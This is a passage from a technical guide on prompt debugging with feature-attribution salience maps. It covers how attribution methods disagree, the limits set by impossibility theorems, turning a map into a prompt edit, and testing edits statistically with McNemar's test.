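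The check takes 103 evaluations, one for the full prompt and 51 for each of the two operators. Leave-one-out takes fewer for a prompt of 50 sentences, so there is little point in testing a gradient map this way. For a prompt of 500 sentences, leave-one-out takes 501 evaluations, and the check becomes worthwhile.

When an API returns only text, the developer can count how often the failure occurs in, for example, ten new answers for each version of the prompt, or 1,030 answers in total. With so few answers per version, many random sets will tie with the map's choice, and a tie shouldn't count as a win for the map. Testing only the map's chosen sentences first, with both operators, needs fewer answers. If the failure is just as frequent without those sentences, the map hasn't found a removable cause and the developer can skip the controls, although there could still be a removable cause if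 the prompt repeats the same instruction elsewhere.

A good result applies only to the prompt wording that was tested. Basu and Chakraborty tried five wordings of the sentiment prompt with GPT-2, and the win rate of attention maps ranged from 43% to 73%. GPT-2 is old and barely beat chance with some of these prompts, so results may well vary less with current models. Even so, the developer should repeat the check after a substantial rewrite before relying on the new map.

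## When attribution methods disagree

Two attribution methods can both beat random controls on the same prompt and still rank its tokens differently. One may rank an instruction first while the other gives it no score. A developer who has run both then needs to know how much the results differ, why they differ, and which method suits the fix they want to make.

### Measures of disagreement

Suppose a prompt reads "Reply briefly but mention deadlines", with one token per word, and the model writes a short reply that leaves out the deadline. Two methods attribute the log-probability of that reply to the words in the prompt, so a positive score means a word made the reply more likely.

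| | Reply | briefly | but | mention | deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Method B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The usual measures of disagreement come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). Several of these measures compare the *k* tokens with the largest absolute scores under each method. For *k* = 3, these are "briefly", "Reply" and "mention" for method A, and "briefly", "mention" and "deadlines" for method B.

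- Top-*k* overlap is the share of these tokens that both methods pick. Here it is two out of three, or 0.67.
- Rank agreement counts only shared tokens that hold the same place in both lists. Only "briefly" does, so it is 0.33.
- Sign agreement counts only shared tokens whose scores have the same sign. It is also 0.33, because the methods disagree about "mention".
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all token pairs that both methods put in the same order. It is eight out of ten, or 0.8.
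- Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order. With *d* for the difference between a token's two ranks and *n* for the number of tokens, it is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). The differences are 2, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which gives 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

The sign of the score for "mention" matters most to the developer. Method A's score implies that the word worked against the omission and may need strengthening, while method B's implies that it contributed to the omission and could be removed. The correlation of 0.70 does not reflect this conflict because the scores were ranked by absolute value, ignoring sign. Ranking them from most positive to most negative lowers the correlation to 0.30.

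An overlap of 0.67 is also close to chance here, since two random lists of three tokens out of five share 60% of their tokens on average. The expected overlap between two random lists of *k* tokens out of *n* is *k*/*n*, so for 10 tokens out of 500 it is only 2%. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), which examines how much explanations of the same prediction can vary, estimates similar random baselines for interpreting disagreement. It also found that measures based on the size of the scores can look stable while the top-ranked features change.

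### The study that named the problem

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Twenty-four thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs instead.

The team then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling method for Shapley values), plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used four datasets and, by the paper's count, eight models, from logistic regression to an image classifier. The only text model was a recurrent network that sorted news by topic. On that model, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. Random rankings would match on about 2%, since the texts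 averaged about 44 words. Rank correlations with the other methods were around 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP, so the rankings were partly similar even though few top words had exactly the same rank.

Chance inflates the overlap scores even more for COMPAS, a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending, because the team compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random lists share 71% of their features on average.

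In an online study, 25 people from universities and companies each saw five pairs of explanations for a COMPAS model and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations rather than faithful ones. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, 12 either relied on personal rules of thumb (seven people) or had no way of resolving them (five), which is the study's headline figure of 86%.

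### Measurements on models that write text

Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, applied the same measures to BART and PEGASUS, two older models that summarise articles. They scored sentences with attention, LIME, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, the last two of which compare the input with reference inputs. The table gives Spearman correlations, averaged over 500 articles for each model.

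| Pair of methods | BART, short BBC articles | PEGASUS, longer CNN and Daily Mail articles |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Attention and Gradient SHAP | – | 0.44 |
| LIME and Gradient SHAP | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.10 | – |

On the BBC articles, attention and LIME had a pairwise rank agreement of 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. LIME was the outlier here, whereas Krishna and colleagues had found it closer to the other methods than KernelSHAP was. Which method is the outlier may therefore depend on the setting.

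Aswani and Shetty tried to reduce the disagreement by grouping sentences with similar meanings and explaining each group separately. For attention and DeepLIFT on the BBC articles, the overlap of the top four sentences rose above 0.85, but the rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.43. At least part of the higher overlap comes from choosing among fewer sentences, since two random lists of four share on average 20% of their sentences in an article of 20 sentences and 67% in a group of six.

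Few comparable figures exist for the kind of model behind current chatbots. The closest 2026 evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who used AttnLRP, CP-LRP and plain gradients to explain 60 failures of small Qwen3 models. The gradient maps were more diffuse, and where the model wrote a forbidden comma, the team judged that the LRP maps better captured the rule against commas. Yet perturbing the tokens ranked highest by gradients fixed 58 of the 60 failures (96.7%), while doing so with either LRP method fixed all 60. A map can therefore look worse and still identify tokens that change the output, although these rates alone don't show how often perturbing random tokens would also have fixed the failures.

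### Two copies of one instruction

Methods can disagree even when software computes each of them perfectly. Take again the prompt that contains "Answer with an apology and nothing else" twice. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the corresponding copy is present, and let *f* be 1 when the model only apologises:

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

With both copies present, the sum is 2, well above the cap. A small change to either copy has no effect, so both gradients are 0. Leave-one-out also gives each copy 0, as before. Integrated gradients starts from a reference input with neither copy and adds both gradually. Each gradient is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, so each copy gets 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

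| Method | Scores | Debugging question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | Would slightly weaker wording in one copy change the reply? | No |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | Would deleting one copy stop the bare apology? | No |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | How much does each copy account for, compared with a prompt that has neither? | Half |

A developer who is about to delete one sentence needs the leave-one-out score. To find out where the apology comes from, they need integrated gradients or Shapley values, because the other two methods don't show that either copy is involved.

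Much of this difference comes from the reference input. If integrated gradients starts from a prompt that already contains the second copy, *f* is 1 along the whole path, so the first copy scores 0, as it does with leave-one-out.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most disagreement arises this way, not from differences in quality. They trained a network on data in which the outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, and X₂ averaged 2. For a case where X₂ is exactly 2, three methods applied to a perfectly fitted network would give X₂ different values, all of them correct. The gradient would be 1, because the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of X₂. Gradient times input would give 2, the full contribution of X₂. Integrated gradients with the average as reference would give 0, because X₂ is at its average.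 Their experiments used tables of numbers, where an average is a natural reference, but prompts have no obvious equivalent.

Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, trace disagreement to interactions, where the effect of one group of features depends on another. They prove that without interactions between groups, a single explanation is best by every faithfulness measure they consider, and they regroup features in tables and images to reduce these interactions. In the apology example, a developer could score the two copies as one segment. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients would then all give it 1. The plain gradient would still be 0, because *f* is flat around the real prompt. But the developer has to know which passages belong together, and in a long prompt that may be what they needed the map to find out.

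Correlation between features can also make methods disagree, even when a feature has a simple additive effect. *GRANITE* (2026) gives an example of this. Some methods remove a feature as if it were independent of the rest, while others account for its relationship to the remaining features. In a prompt, this resembles the choice between replacing a word with a random one and with one that fits the sentence.

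### Whether a conflict says anything about the model

The strictest position comes from a survey of July 2026, Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference input, a path from it to the real input, a way of perturbing the input and a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent. Otherwise the disagreement reflects those choices. They propose a short protocol:

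1. Check that both methods explain the same target and score the same units.
2. Compare their reference inputs and the way they treat absent features.
3. Estimate each method's numerical error by comparing it with a run that uses more steps or samples.
4. Call the disagreement substantive only if it survives all of this.

Suppose an integrated gradients map explains a log-probability token by token, while a leave-one-out map measures how much the answer changes when each sentence is removed. The conflict fails the first check because the maps explain different quantities and divide the prompt into different units. The developer can use both methods to explain the log-probability and add up the token scores within each sentence. This may remove much of the disagreement, since Nguyen found that changing only the quantity being explained can reorder a map considerably. The third check often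 needs only a second run with twice as many steps or deletions.

The protocol is a good way to avoid false alarms, but the principle behind it seems too strong. Leave-one-out and Shapley values can use the same target and remove text in the same way, differing only in which other passages are present when a passage is removed. If the two copies had additive effects, both methods would give the same scores, so the gap between 0 and 0.5 shows that the model responds the same way to either copy alone as to both. In the earlier refund example, where the failure needed both instructions, leave-one-out gave the higher score, 1 compared with 0.5 for Shapley values. As a rough diagnostic, leave-one-out scores well below the Shapley values suggest that passages duplicate each other, and scores well above them suggest that passages work only in combination. In both cases, the gap has to be larger than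 the sampling error.

Other researchers worry more about how disagreement affects users than about what causes it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) argues that practitioners who see conflicting explanations have little concrete evidence for trusting any of them. It proposes training models so that explanation methods agree, but this doesn't help someone who can only edit a prompt, and agreement wouldn't show that the explanations had become more faithful. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that a dishonest practitioner can pick whichever explanation justifies an unfair decision. A developer can do much the same without being dishonest, by running methods until one highlights the sentence they already suspect.

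A recent survey suggests that this worry is realistic. For *Position*, a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 71% had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. As reasons for choosing a method, 53% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% cited popularity and 29% cited rigorous research. While 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, 76% found the explanations at least moderately helpful.

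Prompt developers are in a better position than most of these users because they can test a disputed sentence by changing it and rerunning the prompt. If two maps highlight different sentences, the developer has two to test instead of one. This adds little work in a short prompt, but it becomes a serious burden when the maps share almost nothing in their top 20 or when each test needs many sampled answers.

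### Averaging the maps

Averaging the scores from different methods mixes quantities with different meanings. In the apology example, the four methods give each copy 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The average, 0.25, is neither the effect of deleting one copy nor that copy's share of the joint effect. Adding SmoothGrad, which would also give 0 as long as its noise is small, lowers the average to 0.2 even though the model hasn't changed. Averaging ranks instead of scores removes the differences in scale, but it still mixes different meanings.

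The result also depends on how many of the pooled methods are closely related. Koenen and Wright note that gradient times input and the basic form of LRP are identical in networks built only from ReLU units, so including both would count the same attributions twice. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found a similar pattern among methods that trace a language model's output to its training examples instead of its prompt. Across 12 methods, rankings agreed closely within a family, such as gradient methods, but rankings from different families were not reliable substitutes for one another.

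Averaging makes more sense when all the scores measure the same thing. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) average one method's scores over 25 or more retrained copies of a model, so that interchangeable features tie instead of changing order with each training run. A prompt developer has only one model, but can similarly average repeated runs of a sampling method such as ContextCite.

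### Trusting the winner of a faithfulness test

The choice of faithfulness test can decide which attribution method scores best. Suppose the prompt with the duplicated instruction also has eight harmless sentences. One test could compare each sentence's score with the effect of deleting that sentence alone. Leave-one-out would get a perfect result because it measures that same effect. Another test could delete the two highest-scoring sentences together. Shapley values would rank both copies highest, and deleting them would stop the bare apology. Leave-one-out gives all ten sentences a score of 0, so breaking the ties at random would have only a 1 in 45 chance of picking both copies.

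The ranking of methods may also change from one prompt to the next. When Basu and Chakraborty reworded a sentiment prompt for GPT-2, attention went from 11 percentage points ahead of the gradient to 12 points behind it. A published ranking is therefore weak evidence about which method will do best on a particular prompt. A developer can learn more from a test that imitates the planned edit, such as deleting one sentence if that is the plan.

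### Trusting only the tokens that maps share

Keeping only the tokens that several methods rank highly should remove some of the noise. Limited evidence supports treating outliers with suspicion. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two text classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. No position carried information, so each should have held the top-ranked token equally often. They measured how far each of six methods departed from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For ModernBERT on sequences of full stops and commas, LIME scored 0.07, while the plain gradient scored 0.66 and had a strong bias towards the start of the text.

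In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias. This is expected, because when most methods are close to an even spread, a method far from it will also be far from the others. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were near zero for every method and did not reveal the gradient's bias.

The same experiment shows that agreement between methods can mislead. On sequences of different punctuation marks, all six methods favoured certain positions when explaining BERT, with scores of 0.23 to 0.44. Five of them were closer to the other methods, at an average distance of 0.11 to 0.15, than to an even spread across positions. A developer who trusted this agreement would have focused on uninformative positions. Some of the preference may come from BERT itself, since a network trained on noise can learn to depend on position.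 A faithful method would then show that dependence, but the highlighted tokens would still contain nothing worth editing.

Attribution methods can agree and still be wrong on large language models too. Several methods can rank the same attention sink highest, and excluding such tokens before comparing maps is an easy precaution. Methods can also overlook the same important tokens. For example, gradients and leave-one-out both give the duplicated apology instruction a score of 0, so a developer who kept only the tokens that both ranked highly would discard the cause of the failure.

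Kamp and colleagues also tested three-sentence texts in all six possible sentence orders to separate the effect of a sentence from that of its position. A developer can do something similar by moving a passage that both maps highlight to another part of the prompt and recomputing the maps. If the high scores stay at the old position, the maps probably agreed because of position. If the scores move with the passage, its content is a more likely explanation, provided that the model still produces the same failure.

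## From a salience map to an edit

Even if a salience map has passed the tests for faithfulness and two methods agree on which sentence mattered most, the developer still has to decide how to edit the prompt. They could delete the sentence, reword it, move it, repeat it, or leave it alone and add something elsewhere. The sentence's score doesn't distinguish between these options.

### Removing text and rewriting it

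Most perturbation scores measure the effect of removing text, and gradients measure the effect of very small changes to the numbers that represent a token, but an edit usually does neither. In the refund example, deleting "Answer complaints with an apology and nothing else" stops the bare apology, as leave-one-out correctly shows. But the developer probably still wants an apology, followed by an explanation of how to get the refund. "Apologise and give the next step" and "Apologise briefly, then solve the problem" are both reasonable rewrites, and the old sentence's score doesn't predict which would work better. Automated prompt optimisers have the same problem. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026), for example, masks each segment on failed examples to decide which ones to rewrite, but masking doesn't supply the new wording.

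The gap is especially clear when the edit is to move an instruction. A deletion score compares the prompt with the instruction in its present place to the prompt without it, but the effect of moving the instruction depends on a third prompt, which the method never runs. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that moving the instruction away from the question lowered accuracy by as much as 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 when models sorted single sentences into categories, but made no difference on reasoning benchmarks.

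The best place for instructions can also depend on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested the same block of 160 rules in the system prompt and at the start of the user's message. With the rules in the user's message, Claude Haiku followed 6.6 percentage points more of them and Gemini Flash 8.7 points fewer.

A high score doesn't mean a sentence is at fault, either. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes how common attribution methods, including Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and LRP, give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose a thermometer also picks up heat from its own battery, and a second sensor measures only the battery. The best estimate of the air temperature subtracts a correction based on the second reading. That reading is unrelated to the air temperature, but it gets a high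 score because the calculation uses it. An instruction such as "Ignore the text in email signatures" could have a similar role in a prompt. It might score highly for an answer that is wrong for some other reason, and deleting it would probably make the output worse.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The proof that Nguyen cites against complete and linear methods gives this problem a mathematical form. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), published in the journal PNAS in 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who sees the scores for one input and has to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model would behave if that input changed. The question might be whether slightly more of some feature would raise the output. The theorem has three conditions:

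- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the total change from the reference input.
- The method is linear, so when a model simply adds up separate functions, the scores for those functions add up too. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that change direction near the input while staying the same elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

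Under these conditions, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. For any rule that turns scores into a yes or a no, the chance of being right on the hardest "yes" model and the chance of being right on the hardest "no" model add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose a developer could vary the strength of an instruction from 0 (absent) to 1 (its current wording), and let *f* be the amount by which the instruction raises the log-probability of a bad answer. In model A, *f* rises steadily from 0 to 2. In model B, it rises to 3 at half strength and then falls to 2. If the instruction is the only feature that can receive credit, every complete method gives it a score of 2 in both models. A developer who responded to that high score by weakening the instruction to 0.9 would lower *f* to 1.8 in model A, making the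 bad answer less likely, but raise it to 2.2 in model B, making the bad answer more likely.

A zero score can mislead in the same way. If *f* rose to 3 and then fell back to 0, the instruction would score 0, even though a small change to its wording would have a considerable effect.

The theorem is a worst-case result showing that any way of reading the scores will fail for some models in the class. It doesn't show that a reading will fail for a particular language model. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tables and images, so how often language models behave like model B on real prompts is an open question. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, where each feature has the same effect everywhere.

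The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient or leave-one-out, because neither is complete. The plain gradient distinguishes the two models, with a slope of 2 in model A and −2 in model B, but only for very small changes. Leave-one-out gives the instruction a score of 2 in both models, so a method outside the theorem isn't necessarily more useful for choosing an edit.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution can fail even for very simple functions when a group of features is correlated, and that scoring the features as a group can succeed. This is a reason to score related instructions together, as in the duplicated apology example, although a group's score still describes only the effect of removing the group.

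The most practical way around the theorem is to run the model on the changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that once the question is specific enough, repeated runs can outperform complicated attribution methods. A developer with five candidate rewrites can try all five. The salience map is useful earlier, when the prompt has 500 sentences and the developer has no candidate rewrites yet.

### Instructions that are missing

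A perturbation method compares the prompt with versions that have some of the text removed. Neither the original nor the shortened versions include an instruction that the developer never wrote, so that instruction can't get a score, even if its absence is causing the failure.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) gives the example of a travel assistant whose prompt specifies a friendly tone and forbids handling bookings, but doesn't mention visas. If the assistant plans a week in China without mentioning a visa, a salience map will still highlight something, perhaps the request for enthusiasm about new cultures, but rewriting that request won't supply the missing instruction about visas.

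The team drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and tested prompts that stated only some of them. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average and by up to 93.1%. The models still met 41.1% of the unstated requirements almost every time. That share was 70.7% for formatting requirements but only 22.9% for those that apply only in certain situations. A missing instruction is therefore a likely cause when a failure occurs only for some users or some kinds of request.

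The developer can test this by adding the instruction and running the prompt again. But adding every instruction that might help is a bad idea. Yang and colleagues increased the number of stated requirements from 1 to 19 and found that the models' performance on them could drop by 19%. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle longer lists better, but an added instruction can still interfere with existing ones.

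### Failures on four benchmarks

The most detailed attempt to diagnose realistic failures from salience maps is the April 2026 study by Tan and colleagues. They used AttnLRP to explain their pairs of wrong and right tokens from four standard benchmarks, but only some of the failures yielded a usable pair.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
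| GAIA2 | long agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | coding | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Two of the researchers then read the maps and judged whether each one explained the failure. If it didn't, they looked at an attribution graph, which traces how the scores pass between tokens from layer to layer. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the map alone explained most failures. On MATH, many failures stayed unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model had to calculate 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.41, but wrote "1.40". The prompt contains no misleading word that could explain the last digit. The error arose in the calculation, so changing the wording is unlikely to be the right fix.

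The researchers sorted the explained failures by whether the model gave too little weight to relevant tokens, too much weight to irrelevant ones, or both. Underweighting was the most common on all four benchmarks. In a comparison of 20 IFEval failures, underweighting alone accounted for 70%, overweighting alone for 5% and both together for 25%. When the researchers let the model reason before answering, the figures for 19 of these cases were 58%, 10.5% and 31.5%.

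These labels depend heavily on the people who assign them. Before they discussed their criteria, the two annotators often disagreed.

| | IFEval | MATH | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the map or graph explain the failure? (before discussion) | 71.4% | 50.0% | 47.4% |
| Which pattern is it? (before discussion) | 38.9% | 40.0% | 58.3% |
| Does the map or graph explain the failure? (after discussion) | – | – | 88.2% |
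| Which pattern is it? (after discussion) | – | – | 83.3% |

Each question had three possible answers, so two people choosing evenly at random would agree a third of the time. The 38.9% agreement on IFEval patterns is barely above that, although it comes from only 18 cases. The discussion clearly helped on EvalPlus, but Tan and colleagues give no figures from after the discussion for the other benchmarks. Even good agreement would show only that the annotators agreed on which tokens ought to matter, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

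Usable cases are also a minority, and not all of them lead to a diagnosis. In the samples the team used to measure agreement, 18 of 21 IFEval cases, 5 of 16 MATH cases, and 24 of 34 EvalPlus cases counted as explained. Multiplying these shares by the usable rates suggests that a developer would get a diagnosis for roughly 13% to 18% of failures.

### The forbidden comma

The IFEval failure with the forbidden comma shows how hard it is to get from a diagnosis to an edit. The user asks for an itinerary for a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style without commas, but Qwen3-0.6B puts one after "In the land of thy golden halls". The map contrasts the comma with "and", so positive scores count towards the comma and negative scores count against it.

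The word "commas" in the rule should have a clearly negative score. It does in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in the 0.6B model, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the small model underweighted the rule. Across the IFEval failures, too, the rules on average counted against the wrong token in the larger models but not in the smallest one. This difference is partly expected, because the scores roughly add up to the wrong token's lead over the right one, so some of them must fall when a larger model corrects the error.

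The plain gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean" instead. The researchers count this against the gradient because they regard these words as largely irrelevant. But Shakespearean verse is full of commas, so asking for that style may well have pushed the model towards a comma. Asking for plain prose could have fixed the failure, but the user would no longer get the style they wanted.

Suppose the comma's logit is 2 higher than the logit for "and". A developer can delete the rule and measure the difference again. The invented numbers below show how the same failure could require three different edits.

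| Comma's lead without the rule | Score of the rule | What the rule did | Candidate edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −4 | opposed the comma, but not strongly enough | ask for a different style, or remove commas afterwards with software |
| 2.1 | −0.1 | almost nothing | repeat the rule or move it closer to the end |
| 1 | +1 | made the comma more likely | describe the wanted style without mentioning commas |

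A developer who knows only that the score wasn't clearly negative can't tell the second case from the third. Repeating the rule is sensible in the second case but could make the failure more likely in the third.

### Reading low scores on instructions

All three cases occur in practice. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 questions with a natural one-word answer and forbade that word, for example by asking for the capital of France without "Paris". The model's most likely answer still contained the forbidden word for 624 questions. In 27% of these failures, the instruction had raised the word's probability. In 40%, it had lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to keep the word out of the answer. In the other 33%, it had made little difference.

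Rana recommends leaving the forbidden word out of the prompt, for instance by writing "Do not mention any cities", but didn't test such rewrites. They seem most promising when naming the word raised its probability, and would probably help less when the word is the most natural answer anyway. The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when the word's initial probability was low and in 44% when it was high.

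The experiment also shows the risk of diagnosing failures without looking at successes. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes, so the first figure alone would be misleading. The rise in probability was a better sign, appearing in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Tan and colleagues compared small models' failures with larger models' results on the same prompts, but they didn't label a set of the small models' successes, so it is unclear how often a model that follows a rule also seems to underweight it.

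Some tools already use low scores as a reason to edit. *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (2026) calculates how much each word of a search query contributes to the match with the top documents, and treats words with low or negative scores as candidates for clarification. Most words in a short query are there for a reason, but a long prompt contains a lot of text that should have a low score, so the developer first has to decide which instructions were relevant to the failure.

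People usually strengthen an instruction by repeating it or moving it closer to the question. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the entire prompt, which did better than a single copy in 47 of 70 tests and never did worse. They attribute this to the fact that each token can draw only on earlier ones, so a second copy lets every part of the prompt draw on every other part. When the models reasoned before answering, the effect was neutral or slightly positive. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) found that repeating the task description just before the question recovered performance that models had lost in long contexts.

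If repeating an instruction improves the model's answers, a new salience map may not reflect the improvement. Leave-one-out can give both copies a score near zero, because removing one leaves the other in place. The developer therefore has to judge the edit by the new answers.

Strengthening an instruction can also go too far. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) added a fixed bias to the model's attention to an instruction. This matched or beat the alternatives across 15 tasks, but they also show that too large a bias can crowd out details the model needs for its answer. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a similar side effect. Extra attention to the system prompt helped a small Qwen model stay in French, raising the share of fully French outputs from 31% to 94%. But in a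 slightly larger model, it raised the share of outputs that began to discuss the instruction itself from 19% to at least 56%. Repeating a sentence is milder than these changes to the model's internals, but it makes sense to check for the same problems.

In some failures, the model may already pay too much attention to an instruction. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took problems that a model had solved and added five constraints, on things like length or method, that its solution already met. The constraints should have made no difference, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved only 91.4% of the problems on average, and many models with around 30 to 70 billion parameters solved between 65% and 82%. On mathematics problems, seven models paid more attention to the constraints when they failed than when they succeeded.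 Attention isn't the same as influence, so this is only a hint that emphasising a constraint can distract from the task.

Changing the prompt in any way probably causes some of that drop. When Qi and colleagues paraphrased the mathematics problems at greater length without adding constraints, Qwen2.5-7B solved 92.7% of those it had solved before, compared with 86.5% with the constraints. Paraphrasing alone therefore led to about half as many losses as adding the constraints. A developer who rewords a prompt to fix one failure may break a few answers that used to be right, whatever the new wording.

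### What the masking test fixed

Tan and colleagues' experiment, which fixed nearly all of 60 failures, seems to connect maps directly to repairs. They masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first, which took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient. They suggest from this result that developers could use maps to find and refine the segments behind a wrong output, "greatly enhancing the efficiency of prompt engineering".

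The results support a weaker claim, because a case counted as fixed once the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice, even if the replacement was also wrong or the model didn't finish its answer correctly. In the itinerary, a model that followed "halls" with "bright" and then a comma would have passed the test but still broken the rule.

The experiment had no random control, so the gradient's higher figure shows that the ranking matters, but not how far either method is from chance. In an IFEval prompt of 54 tokens, masking two removes almost 4% of the text, which might be enough to change a close decision. In a GAIA2 prompt of more than 12,000 tokens, two random masks would rarely have any effect, so a success there would be much stronger evidence for the method. The published averages combine all four benchmarks, so they don't separate these cases.

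Nobody rewrote a prompt either, and some masked tokens may have no sensible rewrite. In one of the coding failures, the function should list the even digits between two numbers, *a* and *b*, given in either order. The model starts its loop at *a* instead of at the smaller number, and the map highlights "(a". If this is the first parameter in the function's definition, masking it might well change the prediction, but a developer can't remove it without breaking the function. A better edit might be to add "*a* can be larger than *b*", which the map can't score because it isn't in the prompt. The maps also cover text the model has already written, so some of the masked tokens may have been ones the developer can't edit.

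The test also doesn't match the most common diagnosis. Masking removes tokens that favour the wrong output, so it is a reasonable trial of deleting them. But in most of the failures, relevant tokens had too little weight. The natural fix for those is to strengthen an instruction, and masking doesn't test whether that works.

### Candidate edits and their checks

The table lists edits that each pattern might suggest. For each edit, the developer also has to generate new answers for the prompt that failed and for some prompts that worked before.

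| Pattern in the map | Candidate edit | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| High score for the wrong output on a sentence that contains a mistake | correct or delete the sentence | make a similar edit elsewhere and see whether it helps just as much |
| High score on a sentence the task needs | leave it alone and look for mistakes in the text around it | change the neighbouring text while keeping the sentence |
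| Score near zero on a relevant rule | repeat the rule or move it closer to the question | measure the wrong token's lead with and without the rule, and look for answers that discuss the rule or neglect the task |
| A rule favours the output it forbids | describe the wanted output without naming the forbidden one | compare the forbidden output's probability under the old rule, the new rule and no rule |
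| A rule clearly opposes the wrong output, which still wins | change the text that favours the wrong output, or filter the answer afterwards | confirm that the answer still does what the user asked |
| No passage supports the missing content | add an instruction | test inputs where it applies and inputs where it doesn't, along with the older requirements |
| Most of the score falls on text the model wrote | none yet | hold that text fixed and compute the scores for the prompt again |
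| Scores spread evenly over a calculation | give the model a calculator or use a stronger model | repeat the calculation with different numbers |

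## Whether salience-guided edits improve model behaviour

An edit that fixes one failure can break other answers, so a developer has to compare the old and new prompts on many inputs, preferably ones that played no part in choosing the edit, to find out whether it helped overall. Even a clear improvement doesn't show that the salience map was useful, because the developer might have found an equally good edit without it.

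### Comparing the old and new prompts

Suppose a developer runs both prompts on the same 200 test inputs. The old prompt fails on 40 of them. The new one fixes 18 of those failures but breaks 8 answers that were right before.

| | New prompt succeeds | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt succeeds | 152 | 8 |
| Old prompt fails | 18 | 22 |

Failures fall from 40 to 30, which looks like a solid improvement. But both prompts had the same result on 174 inputs, so the evidence comes from the other 26. If the edit made no real difference, each of those 26 changes was equally likely to be a fix or a break. The developer can therefore calculate how often 26 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8:

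p = 2 · Σₖ₌₀⁸ C(26, k) / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.08

This is the exact form of McNemar's test, and its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value depends heavily on how many answers the new prompt broke. If the prompt had fixed ten failures and broken nothing, the total would also have fallen to 30, but p would have been 0.002.

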